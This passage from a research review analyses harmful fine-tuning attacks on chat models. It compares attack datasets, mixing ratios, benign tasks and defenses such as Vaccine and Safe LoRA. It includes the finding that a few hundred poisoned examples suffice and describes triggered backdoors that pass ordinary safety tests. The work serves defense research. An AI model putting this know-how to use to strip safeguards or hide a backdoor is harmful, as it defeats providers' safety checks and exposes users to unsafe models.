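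Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three epochs on 1,000 examples of dialogue summarization mixed with 100 harmful ones, so p was about 0.09. They asked the fine-tuned model 100 questions from AdvBench. The ASR was the share of answers that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and GPT-4.1 separately graded the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

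| Model | ASR | Average grade | Summarization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| After fine-tuning with RTA | 0.16 | 1.31 | 0.53 |
| After fine-tuning with LAT-Harm | 0.98 | 4.96 | 0.53 |

The same number of harmful examples removed almost all refusals in one case and few in the other. The ASR of 0.16 comes from only 100 test questions, but its margin of error is about 7 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. Both models learned to summarize equally well.

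The ASRs understate the gap in severity. If every refusal received a grade of 1, the answers that counted as successful attacks averaged about 2.9 with RTA, which is borderline on the scale, and close to 5 with LAT-Harm. Many of the RTA "successes" may have been vague answers that contained no refusal phrase.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. LAT-Harm's question-answer pairs directly teach the model to produce particularly harmful content, while RTA appears less harmful. Even identity-shifting data with no toxic content raised the attack success rate to 0.75 in a separate run with more training.

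The way examples were selected may explain part of the RTA result. People often fail to provoke harmful answers from an AI assistant, so a red-team conversation may not contain one, and training on a refusal would strengthen alignment. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every example, but Hu and colleagues say only that RTA includes toxic content.

The SPF experiments fit this explanation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained the same Llama model on PureBad, which has the same parent dataset as RTA, and the model's ASR rose from 0.015 to 0.955 after five epochs. However, they used no benign data, trained for two more epochs and tested on HEx-PHI with a different judge. The careful selection of examples is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the gap between PureBad and RTA.

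Two other differences could have favored LAT-Harm. Its direct requests may resemble the AdvBench test questions more closely than the red-team conversations do, which would help the attack transfer to the test. Its answers may also be longer, which could give them more weight in the loss. Hu and colleagues did not test either possibility. LAT-Harm was a strong attack on all four models they tried, with an undefended ASR of at least 0.96 on each, but they report the RTA comparison for only one.

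The experiment also leaves out BeaverTails, which most of the benchmarks use. A rough comparison suggests that BeaverTails is a weaker attack per example than PureBad. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 BeaverTails examples with no benign data. The average harmfulness score from their classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.47 at their lowest learning rate and to 0.73 at twice that rate. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 100 PureBad examples, at a learning rate between those two, and it received the top harmfulness grade on 80% of test prompts. The metrics and training methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

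A weak attack makes defenses hard to judge. With RTA, even a perfect defense could lower the ASR by only 12 points before reaching the original model's level. One method that Hu and colleagues compared, which mixes refusals into the training data, cut the ASR to 0.00 with RTA but only to 0.93 with LAT-Harm. A low ASR after a defense is informative only if the paper also reports the undefended ASR for the same harmful data.

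## Does the choice of benign task change the result?

At the usual mixing ratios, benign examples make up 80% to 95% of the uploaded data, so the task they come from could matter as much as the source of the harmful examples. The benign task affects both benchmark metrics, the harmful score and the fine-tune accuracy.

### The usual tasks

| Task | Input | Target answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
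| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | One word, "positive" or "negative" | Accuracy, by string matching |
| AG News | A news article | The name of one of four categories | Accuracy, by string matching |
| GSM8K | A grade-school math problem | A worked solution, several sentences long | Accuracy of the final number |
| SAMSum | A chat between two or more people | A short summary | Word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-1) |
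| AlpacaEval | An open-ended instruction | Free text, often several paragraphs | Helpfulness, as judged by a GPT model |
| Alpaca | An open-ended instruction | Free text of any length | Helpfulness, as judged by a GPT model |

Classification tasks are popular largely because they are convenient. Huang and colleagues say in their survey that they chose SST-2 because it is public and reflects a plausible use of a fine-tuning service. It also suits their training settings, since 20 epochs bring the training loss close to zero even at their low learning rate. Classification answers can be scored for free by string matching, whereas AlpacaEval needs a paid judge model for every answer.

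### The Vaccine comparison

In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended Llama-2-7B on mixtures with AG News and AlpacaEval, as well as the SST-2 and GSM8K mixtures compared earlier. The model scored 52.80% with SST-2, 52.60% with AG News, 68.40% with GSM8K and 67.80% with AlpacaEval. The scores for the two classification tasks, SST-2 and AG News, differ by one answer out of 500, and the scores for the two tasks with long answers are about 15 points higher.

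The GSM8K run had 12.5 times as many harmful exposures as an SST-2 run, so its result doesn't establish that long-answer tasks make the attack worse. Under the default setting, the undefended model's loss on its alignment data began to climb after about 1,500 weight updates. An SST-2 run has 4,000 updates, and the GSM8K run had 50,000.

The size of the upload changes the score even when the task stays the same. With SST-2 and p = 0.05, raising n from 500 to 2,500 moved the undefended score from 49.60% to 61.40%. That 11.8-point rise is most of the gap between SST-2 and GSM8K.

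AlpacaEval had only 700 examples, so size seems a poor explanation for its result. But if the run lasted 100 epochs, as in the Booster paper, the model had 3.5 times as many exposures to harmful examples as with SST-2.

Given the labeling problem described earlier, these scores probably come from runs at p = 0.05. At p = 0.1, the gap between SST-2 and GSM8K was probably about 22 points, based on the baseline scores in the paper's test of LoRA setups. The same difference in size applies to that gap.

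### Runs of equal size disagree

A fairer comparison keeps n and the number of epochs the same for every task. The Booster experiments, Nguyen and colleagues, and *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) all did this, using 1,000 examples and 20 epochs. *Beyond Average Safety* used newer models and a much higher ratio, p = 0.5. The table shows the harmful score of the undefended baseline.

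| Setup | Model | p | SST-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 33.70% | 14.80% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 36.29% | 23.94% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.5 | 54.6% | 63.7% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.5 | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.4% |

In both Llama-2-7B rows, SST-2 is worse for safety than GSM8K, the reverse of the Vaccine result. In the other three rows, the two tasks give similar scores except on the smallest model, where GSM8K is worse by 9 points. Each of those two scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across three random seeds. AG News, which the table leaves out, stayed within half a point of SST-2 on all three newer models.

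Answer length could explain part of this pattern. With the token counts assumed earlier, the harmful share of answer tokens at p = 0.5 is about 98% for SST-2 and 50% for GSM8K, a much smaller gap than at p = 0.1. However, the models, their alignment and the ratio all change between the rows, and nobody has varied answer length alone.

### What benign training does to the loss on harmful answers

The benign examples may also directly help or hinder the attack. In the survey, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on different data and tracked its loss on harmful answers during training, both for the attack's own examples and for harmful examples the model never trained on.

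Training on SST-2 alone raised both losses slightly. Training on GSM8K alone lowered them, but by less than training on harmful data or on a half-and-half mixture did. Huang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is more like the harmful dataset because both consist of questions and answers, so learning one makes the other easier to learn. SST-2 is a classification task and may have little in common with either.

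These runs used pure datasets, but a little calculus connects them to mixtures. Let g_H be the gradient of the average loss on harmful examples and g_B the gradient on benign ones. If every example counts equally, one small training step with learning rate η changes the harmful loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_H \approx -\eta\,\big[\,p\,\lVert g_H\rVert^2 + (1-p)\,g_H\cdot g_B\,\big]$$

The first term is the attack itself, and it always lowers the harmful loss. The effect of the second term depends on the benign task. The benign examples add to the attack if the benign and harmful gradients point in broadly similar directions, as the GSM8K result suggests, and work against it if the gradients point in opposing directions, as with SST-2. At p = 0.1 the benign term has nine times the weight of the harmful one, so even slight alignment or opposition between the gradients could matter.

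The opposition from SST-2 probably doesn't last. Once the model has learned to output the right label, its loss on the benign examples is near zero and g_B almost vanishes, while the model still has a lot to learn from the harmful answers.

GSM8K mixtures were less harmful in the two Llama-2-7B comparisons of equal size, although the loss measurements suggest they should be more harmful. Either other effects, such as token share, outweigh the effect on harmful loss, or harmful loss is a poor guide to behavior. The survey itself gives some support to the second explanation, since training on GSM8K alone lowered the harmful loss but did not significantly raise the harmful score.

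The question-answering explanation is also hard to tell apart from a simpler one based on answer length. Fine-tuning on SST-2 trains the model to reply with one word, which makes any long answer less likely, harmful or not. Fine-tuning on GSM8K trains it to answer questions in several sentences. Fine-tuning on questions with one-word answers, or on classification with long written justifications, would separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not run either test.

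### Similarity to the alignment data

According to Huang and colleagues, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that safeguards are more fragile when the provider's alignment dataset and the customer's fine-tuning dataset are more alike. The paper recommends more varied alignment data, so that a customer's dataset is less likely to resemble it closely.

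The GSM8K explanation relies on a different kind of similarity, between the benign task and the *harmful* data. The two kinds are hard to separate in benchmarks built on BeaverTails, because the alignment data and the attack data contain the same kinds of questions, and a task with questions and written answers resembles both. Under either explanation, mixing the harmful examples with SST-2 should damage safety less than mixing them with open-ended instructions. AlpacaEval's high score in the Vaccine paper fits that expectation, but the possible difference in epochs could also explain it.

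Similarity can also help the defender, depending on when the provider uses the safety data. *Mimicking User Data* (Eiras et al., 2024) mixes safety examples into the customer's fine-tuning run, and Huang and colleagues report that this defense may work better when the examples imitate the format and prompting style of the customer's task. This need not conflict with the result from Hsiung and colleagues, who studied safety data that the model learned before fine-tuning, which later training can overwrite.

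### Low harm and high accuracy

The choice of benign task matters most when a defense has to preserve accuracy as well as safety. Entesari and Fazlyab propose a defense for the fine-tuning stage and compare it with seven others. Because a low average loss on safety examples can hide a few severe failures, they use a chance constraint, which limits how often something may fail. They aim for no more than 5% of safety examples to have a loss more than 0.1 above the aligned model's. The method follows the ordinary training update unless that would break the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction that respects it.

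The table shows some of their results for Qwen-3.5-4B at p = 0.5, averaged over three seeds. SafeGrad adjusts the training gradient when it conflicts with a gradient that preserves alignment. AsFT penalizes weight changes that depart from the direction of alignment. Safe LoRA repairs the weights after training.

| Model or defense | SST-2 HS | SST-2 FA | GSM8K HS | GSM8K FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
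| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Undefended baseline | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On SST-2, the last three defenses kept harm near the aligned level, with accuracy about 2 points below the undefended baseline. Results on AG News also suggested that these defenses reduce accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, however, Safe LoRA and AsFT kept harm low because the model failed to learn the task, and its accuracy ended up lower than before fine-tuning. The chance constraint did better, but its accuracy of 26.7% (with a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds) was less than half of the baseline's and slightly below the 28.0% that the original Qwen model scored before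 the researchers aligned it.

Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that none of the defenses they compared achieved both high accuracy and low harm on GSM8K. They base this on Qwen-3.5-4B, and their other two models support it less clearly. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeGrad matched the undefended baseline's accuracy (35.8% against 35.5%) with a harmful score of 82.4%, not far above the aligned model's 78.6%. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the chance constraint slightly beat the undefended baseline's accuracy, 32.5% to 30.0%, with harm at the aligned model's level. But that baseline was weak, since the original model scored 38.0% and Booster reached 59.7% with a harmful score of 61.9%, 7 points above the aligned model's.

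The "aligned level" is also a lenient standard for some of these models. Aligning Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails' safe answers *raised* its harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6%, so a defense that keeps the score at that level still leaves a very unsafe model.

An older experiment found a similar split between tasks. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which penalizes changes to weights that were important in earlier training. With SST-2, the middle of three penalty strengths lowered the harmful score from 48.20% to 44.60% and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. With GSM8K, the same strength did not lower the harmful score. The strongest penalty cut the GSM8K harmful score from 69.40% to 42.80%, but accuracy fell from 20.20% to 6.20%.

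This is probably because classification requires the model to change very little. Before any customer fine-tuning, the model aligned with Vaccine scored 17.60% on SST-2, far worse than guessing between two labels. It probably wasn't answering with a label at all, so much of what it had to learn was the answer format. A defense that allows only small weight changes can let the model learn that format but not get better at arithmetic.

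### What a result on SST-2 can show

SST-2 is a reasonable test of whether harmful examples break a model's refusals and whether a defense prevents it. It may be a demanding test if the code weights tokens equally, because the one-word labels then contribute very little to the loss. But SST-2 results can't establish that the harmful score would be similar with another task, since whether SST-2 or GSM8K gave the higher score changed between setups.

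SST-2 is a poor test of whether the customer still gets a useful model. In the Qwen-3.5-4B experiment, the eight defenses scored between 94.3% and 97.5% on SST-2, and between 13.5% and 65.5% on GSM8K. The aligned model already scored 94.0% on SST-2, so a defense that blocked all learning would have passed. The accuracy test also had only 200 items, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at this level. Most of the differences among the SST-2 accuracies are therefore within noise.

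AG News does not solve the problem. The original Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% on it before any training, which is suspiciously high for a four-way choice. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as correct if it contains the right label, so a wordy answer that mentions several categories could be marked correct.

GSM8K leaves more room for improvement, but only if the model is capable enough to use it. Nguyen and colleagues' undefended Llama-2-7B reached 10.90% accuracy, so a defense that destroyed the model's arithmetic could lower that by at most 11 points. The summarization task in the GradShield experiments avoids both problems, because fine-tuning raised the score substantially. Whatever the task, papers need to report the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning as well as its final accuracy, because only the difference measures how much the model learned.

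## How much harmful data does it take, and is it the share or the number that counts?

The first experiments on harmful fine-tuning used tiny datasets with no benign task mixed in. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples from Anthropic's red-team data. The table shows the harmfulness rate, the percentage of their 330 test prompts for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the worst grade.

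| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The 10-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Using 100 examples instead added only 3 points, about the size of the sampling error. Llama-2 needed more examples, but its rate had also stopped rising by 50.

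The Llama-2 runs used a batch size of 10 for 5 epochs, so 10 examples gave 5 weight updates and 50 examples gave 25. The model may have needed more examples or just more training. Qi and colleagues found that the 100-example attack worked about equally well with different numbers of epochs, but they didn't report the same check for 10 examples.

They contrast these numbers with the thousands or millions of examples that developers use for safety training, and conclude that such training changes a model only near the surface. Both models are now old. The experiments show that a small number of harmful examples can be enough when the fine-tuning data contains nothing else, but they don't show whether the share matters, because p was 1 in every run.

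### Raising the ratio in a fixed-size upload

In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues kept the upload at 1,000 examples and raised the harmful share p from 0 to 0.2. The harmful score of the undefended Llama-2-7B rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. Vaccine's advantage over this baseline grew to 9.8 points at p = 0.05 and shrank to 3.4 points at p = 0.2.

Raw scores are awkward to compare here because the two models start from different places. At p = 0, the model aligned with Vaccine already had the lower score, 42.4%. It helps to ask what fraction of the safe answers the attack turned into unsafe ones:

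$$\text{safe answers lost} = \frac{HS_p - HS_0}{100 - HS_0}$$

HS₀ is the score before any harmful examples enter the training data. The measure is net, since some answers may also change from unsafe to safe.

| p | HS, undefended | HS, Vaccine | Vaccine's advantage | Safe answers lost, undefended | Safe answers lost, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.2 points | – | – |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 42.2% | 7.6 points | 2% | 0% |
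| 0.05 | 52.6% | 42.8% | 9.8 points | 8% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 points | 13% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 56.6% | 3.4 points | 22% | 25% |

Up to p = 0.05, Vaccine resisted the attack almost completely. At p = 0.2, it lost slightly more of its safe answers than the undefended model, and its advantage over that model was smaller than at p = 0, which the final scores alone would not show.

Huang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the protection runs out. They found that fine-tuning moved the model's hidden embeddings on the alignment data further as p rose. Vaccine trains the model to withstand perturbations up to a fixed size, ρ, so there is little reason to expect protection once the drift exceeds that size. Consistent with this, raising ρ from 2 to 10 in a separate experiment lowered the harmful score from 49.0% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on SST-2 from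 93.6% to 89.0%.

The best defense depended on the ratio. Up to p = 0.1, Vaccine had the lowest harmful score of the methods compared. At p = 0.2, VLGuard, a defense that acts during fine-tuning, scored 53.6%, and EWC scored 50.6%. EWC's harmful score was the same at every ratio, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% at p = 0 to 80.6% at p = 0.2.

The undefended model's accuracy on the customer's task stayed between 94.2% and 94.8% at all five mixing ratios, so a provider couldn't have detected the attack by measuring it.

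The model that never had safety training reached its plateau quickly. Its harmful score rose from 34.2% at p = 0 to 65.6% with 10 harmful examples and 81.0% with 50, then stayed near 80%. Alignment slowed the attack, and the aligned model's score had not levelled off by p = 0.2, where the sweep ended.

### Higher ratios and newer models

Entesari and Fazlyab varied p from 0.05 to 0.5 on Qwen-3.5-4B, also with 1,000 examples. The scores below are averages over three random seeds. The aligned model had a harmful score of 35.0% before fine-tuning.

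| Defense and benign task | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SST-2 | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| None, AG News | 43.4% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| None, GSM8K | 47.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Vaccine, SST-2 | 57.5% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Booster, SST-2 | 46.4% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Lisa, SST-2 | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeGrad, SST-2 | 37.7% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
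| Safe LoRA, SST-2 | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Chance constraint, SST-2 | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

The undefended curves flatten between p = 0.25 and p = 0.5. Doubling the harmful examples from 250 to 500 added only about 3 points on each task, which is within the spread between seeds. On all three tasks, 50 harmful examples (p = 0.05) caused about 40% as much damage as 500 (p = 0.5).

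The sweep has no run at p = 0, so some of that early damage may come from the benign task. The original Qwen model scored 43.0% before the researchers gave it their own safety training, almost the same as the undefended model at p = 0.05 on SST-2. So at low ratios, the attack may mostly have undone that extra training. The SST-2 model became clearly less safe than the original Qwen model only at p = 0.25 and above.

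For this model, at least, accuracy on GSM8K fell only slightly as harmful examples replaced benign ones. It was 66.5% at p = 0.05, with 950 math problems, and 63.3% at p = 0.5, with 500.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) report a very different curve in *Learning to Stay Safe*. They mixed harmful examples into Alpaca at ratios from 0.01 to 0.09 and fine-tuned five chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 0.3% to 8.7% of the harmful test prompts. The table shows their attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary fine-tuning.

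| Model | Before | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.09 | Harmful data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 69.7% | 62.7% | 63.3% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 72.3% | 79.0% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 94.8% | 96.9% |

Nearly all the damage occurred with 1% harmful data, and adding nine times as many harmful examples had no consistent effect. The attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell steadily as the share of harmful data rose.

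This result is less dramatic than it looks. Alpaca consists of open-ended instructions, which can weaken refusals even without harmful examples, and this sweep has no run at p = 0 to measure that effect. The ratio also doesn't determine the number of harmful examples. One percent of a 1,000-example upload is 10 examples, while 1% of the full Alpaca collection of about 52,000 is more than 500.

The training and test data may also overlap. For the runs on harmful data only, Goel and colleagues trained on 300 pairs from HEx-PHI, which is also their test benchmark. If the mixed runs used the same pairs, the ASR partly measures memorization. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because models fine-tuned on the harmful pairs also gave harmful answers to 85% of the prompts in HarmBench, a different benchmark.

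### Why the curves flatten in different places

GPT-3.5 Turbo plateaued at 10 harmful examples and Qwen-3.5-4B at about 250, while the aligned Llama-2-7B in the Vaccine paper had not plateaued by 200. The number of examples is therefore not directly comparable across these experiments.

The mismatch is larger when measured in exposures, the number of harmful examples times the number of epochs. Ten examples over five epochs, or 50 exposures, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. In the Vaccine experiments, 200 examples over 20 epochs, or 4,000 exposures, raised the harmful score by 11 points.

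Training settings account for part of this. Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. The Vaccine and Qwen experiments trained only LoRA weights at 0.00001, and Goel and colleagues used LoRA at 0.0001. A higher rate makes each harmful example change the weights more, so the curve flattens earlier. The examples also differed, since Qi and colleagues had checked each one by hand, while a random draw from BeaverTails includes mild ones.

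The starting harmful score matters too, because a model that starts with a higher score has fewer safe answers to lose. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments on SST-2 at p = 0.5, the harmful score rose by 19.6 points on Qwen-3.5-4B and by 12.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama model started at 78.6%, so it lost 58% of its remaining safe answers, compared with 30% for the Qwen model.

With 100 harmful examples in 1,000, the undefended model lost about 13% of its safe answers both in the Vaccine paper and on Qwen-3.5-4B, although the harmful scores were 55.2% and 43.7%, respectively. In the Booster paper, where the harmful score rose from 1.30% to 33.70%, the model lost 33% of its safe answers. The loss may have been larger there because the well-aligned model had more answers near the boundary between refusing and complying, or because the stronger LoRA setup increased the effect of the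 harmful examples.

### Separating the share from the number

Huang and colleagues ran a second sweep for Vaccine that kept the harmful share p at 0.05 and raised the number of training examples n from 500 to 2,500, so the number of harmful examples rose from 25 to 125. The table lists the runs from both sweeps in order of the number of harmful examples. Each run lasted 20 epochs with a batch size of 5, so the number of weight updates is four times n.

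| Harmful examples | p | n | Weight updates | HS, undefended | HS, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 500 | 2,000 | 49.6% | 41.4% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| 75 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 54.6% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 57.6% | 51.4% |
| 125 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 61.4% | 55.4% |
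| 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 60.0% | 56.6% |

In this order, the harmful scores rise at almost every step. The share predicts them poorly, since the five runs at p = 0.05 cover nearly the whole range, from 49.6% to 61.4%. In the most direct comparison, between the two runs with 100 harmful examples, halving the share from 0.1 to 0.05 did not weaken the attack. The score was 2.4 points higher, but with 500 test questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the increase could be noise.

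A simple approximation explains why dilution might not help. Suppose that every example counts equally in the loss and that the average harmful gradient, g_H, stays about the same during training. Each update with learning rate η then pushes the weights in the harmful direction by η p g_H. Training for E epochs with batch size B takes nE/B updates, so the total harmful push is

$$\frac{nE}{B}\,\eta\,p\,g_H = \frac{\eta E}{B}\,(pn)\,g_H$$

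The harmful share p and the dataset size n matter only through their product, the number of harmful examples. Adding benign examples shrinks the harmful part of each update but also adds updates, and the two effects cancel.

The cancellation depends on the provider training for a fixed number of epochs, as in all the sweeps above. If the provider instead stops after a fixed number of updates T, the total push is Tηp g_H, which depends on the share of harmful examples and not on their number. An attacker who pads 100 harmful examples with more benign data would then dilute the attack. Whether the share or the number counts therefore depends partly on how the provider sets the length of training.

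The approximation also doesn't account for some of the results of the Vaccine experiments. In the first sweep, 200 harmful examples raised the score by 11.4 points, or about 0.057 points per example. At that rate, the 100 harmful examples added between n = 500 and n = 2,500 should have raised the score by 5.7 points, but it rose by 11.8. The other increase of about 6 points coincided with 1,900 more benign examples and 8,000 more updates.

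Huang and colleagues note that benign data alone did little to break alignment at the sample sizes they tried, so the benign examples are probably not harmful in themselves. Longer training may be the better explanation. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so updates don't shrink in proportion as the loss falls. A longer run can therefore move the weights further from the aligned model.

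To test this, researchers would need to hold the harmful examples at 100 and the number of updates constant while changing only the amount of benign data. Neither Vaccine sweep does that. The results are good evidence that the share of harmful data isn't all that matters, but weaker evidence that only the number of harmful examples matters, since that number and the length of training rise together across the second sweep.

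### What the other examples teach

Diluting the harmful data with refusals weakened the attack, although diluting it with sentiment labels had not. Qi and colleagues kept their 100 harmful examples, added safety examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture for five epochs.

| Harmful examples | Safety examples | p | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
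| 100 | 0 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 72.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 23.0% |

The harmfulness rate fell by almost 70 points even though the number of harmful examples stayed the same. This differs from the SST-2 result because the added refusals directly counteract the harmful examples, while sentences with sentiment labels teach the model nothing about harmful requests.

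The mixing ratio alone does not fully describe a training set. Two uploads with p = 0.5 can give very different results, depending on whether the other half consists of movie reviews or refusals. The refusals did not return the rate to the original model's 1.8%. Most of their benefit came from the first 50.

### Triggers change the arithmetic

An attacker can avoid the conflict with refusals by using a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a few unusual words, to the harmful requests in the training data, and includes similar requests that lack the trigger and are answered with refusals. The model learns to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

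Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger of three "magic words" and 100 ordinary safety examples. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on normal test prompts, close to the original model's, and 63.3% when the trigger was added to the same prompts. When the harmful examples had no trigger, the same mix had produced a rate of 23.0%. With the trigger, the safety examples did less to offset the attack, and they helped hide it from an ordinary safety test.

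Goel and colleagues repeated the idea with 150 triggered examples and 150 refusals. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 4.7% of harmful prompts without the trigger and 91.7% with it. Three of the other four models also had ASRs above 90% with the trigger, but Phi-3.5-mini reached only 10.0%.

Backdoor research has produced the clearest claim that the number counts. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. The number was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They found the same pattern during fine-tuning.

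That result does not necessarily apply to attacks without a trigger. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it does little to undo the triggered behavior. An ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack is meant to change how the model responds to all harmful requests, so any refusals in the mix work against it. The Vaccine comparison at 100 harmful examples is consistent with attacks needing a near-constant number of such examples, but its benign data had nothing to do with refusing.

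Model size may matter as well. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 23 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets with up to 2% poisoned examples. Larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster. This suggests that thresholds from 7-billion-parameter models may be too optimistic for the much larger models that companies host. Because they compared models at given poisoning rates, the results do not settle whether the share or the number of harmful examples is responsible.

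### Do defenses keep working as the ratio rises?

Vaccine's advantage shrank as the ratio rose, but the Qwen-3.5-4B sweep suggests that whether a defense fails at high ratios depends on where it acts. The harmful scores of Safe LoRA and the chance constraint hardly changed between p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, so their advantage over the undefended model grew with the ratio. With Lisa and SafeGrad, the score rose slowly. However, a flat harmful score can also mean that the defense stopped the model from learning much at all, as the GSM8K results in the previous section showed.

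Vaccine and Booster, the two alignment-stage defenses, did worse than no defense at every ratio. Booster's gap grew from about 4 points at p = 0.05 to 12 at p = 0.5, while Vaccine's stayed between 14 and 17. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that such methods redistribute harm when the harmful fraction is large, but that does not explain why Vaccine did 15 points worse with only 50 harmful examples.

Another possibility is that longer alignment left the Vaccine and Booster models less safe before any customer data arrived. Entesari and Fazlyab aligned them for 20 epochs and the ordinary model for 3, and the sweep gives a score before the attack only for the ordinary model. The result also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B with SST-2, Vaccine lowered the harmful score at p = 0.5 from 91.0% to 85.1%.

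Goel and colleagues found that the ASR stayed roughly flat as the harmful ratio rose under two defenses that act during fine-tuning. Constrained SFT limits how far the model's first few output tokens can move from the original model. Their own method, adaptive regularization, penalizes departures from the original model, more strongly when a separate critic rates a training batch as risky. Across the five models and ratios from 0.01 to 0.09, the ASR was 3–12% with constrained SFT and 1–9% with adaptive regularization.

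Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed a defense for cases where the share of harmful data is unknown. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, they argue that methods that simulate an attack in advance adapt poorly when the real attack is larger. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler gives every uploaded example its own weight and updates the weights as the model trains on the provider's safety data and the weighted upload together. If an example has a much higher loss under this model than under one that fits only the upload, it probably conflicts with the safety data, and its weight falls.

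The provider doesn't need to estimate p because the weights come from the uploaded data. Hu and colleagues tested values of p from 0 to 1 and report an average improvement of more than 50% over earlier methods, and of 74.4% at p = 0.9.

High ratios are in one respect an easy test for such a method. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, only 100 are benign, so a defense that ignored almost the whole upload would have an excellent harmful score. The simplified calculation used in practice assumes that the loss under the model that fits only the upload is close to zero, so it lowers the weight of any example whose loss stays high. This might include a difficult but harmless math problem.

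### How realistic are ratios of 10% and more?

Benchmarks choose the harmful share p rather than estimating it from real uploads. A simple calculation supports Huang and colleagues' view that screening would catch a heavily harmful upload. The moderation model in their survey missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. In a clean upload of 1,000 examples, it would flag about 36, with a standard deviation of about 6. With p = 0.1, it would flag about 125, far too many for a clean upload. With p = 0.01, it would flag about 45, which could easily happen by chance in a clean upload.

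If the provider removed the flagged examples, a harmful ratio of 10% would fall to about 0.9%. The original upload would have to be about 58% harmful for 10% of the remaining data to be harmful. A person who read 20 random examples from the upload would also have an 88% chance of finding at least one harmful answer at p = 0.1, and an 18% chance at p = 0.01. In a dataset of sentiment labels, a harmful answer would stand out immediately.

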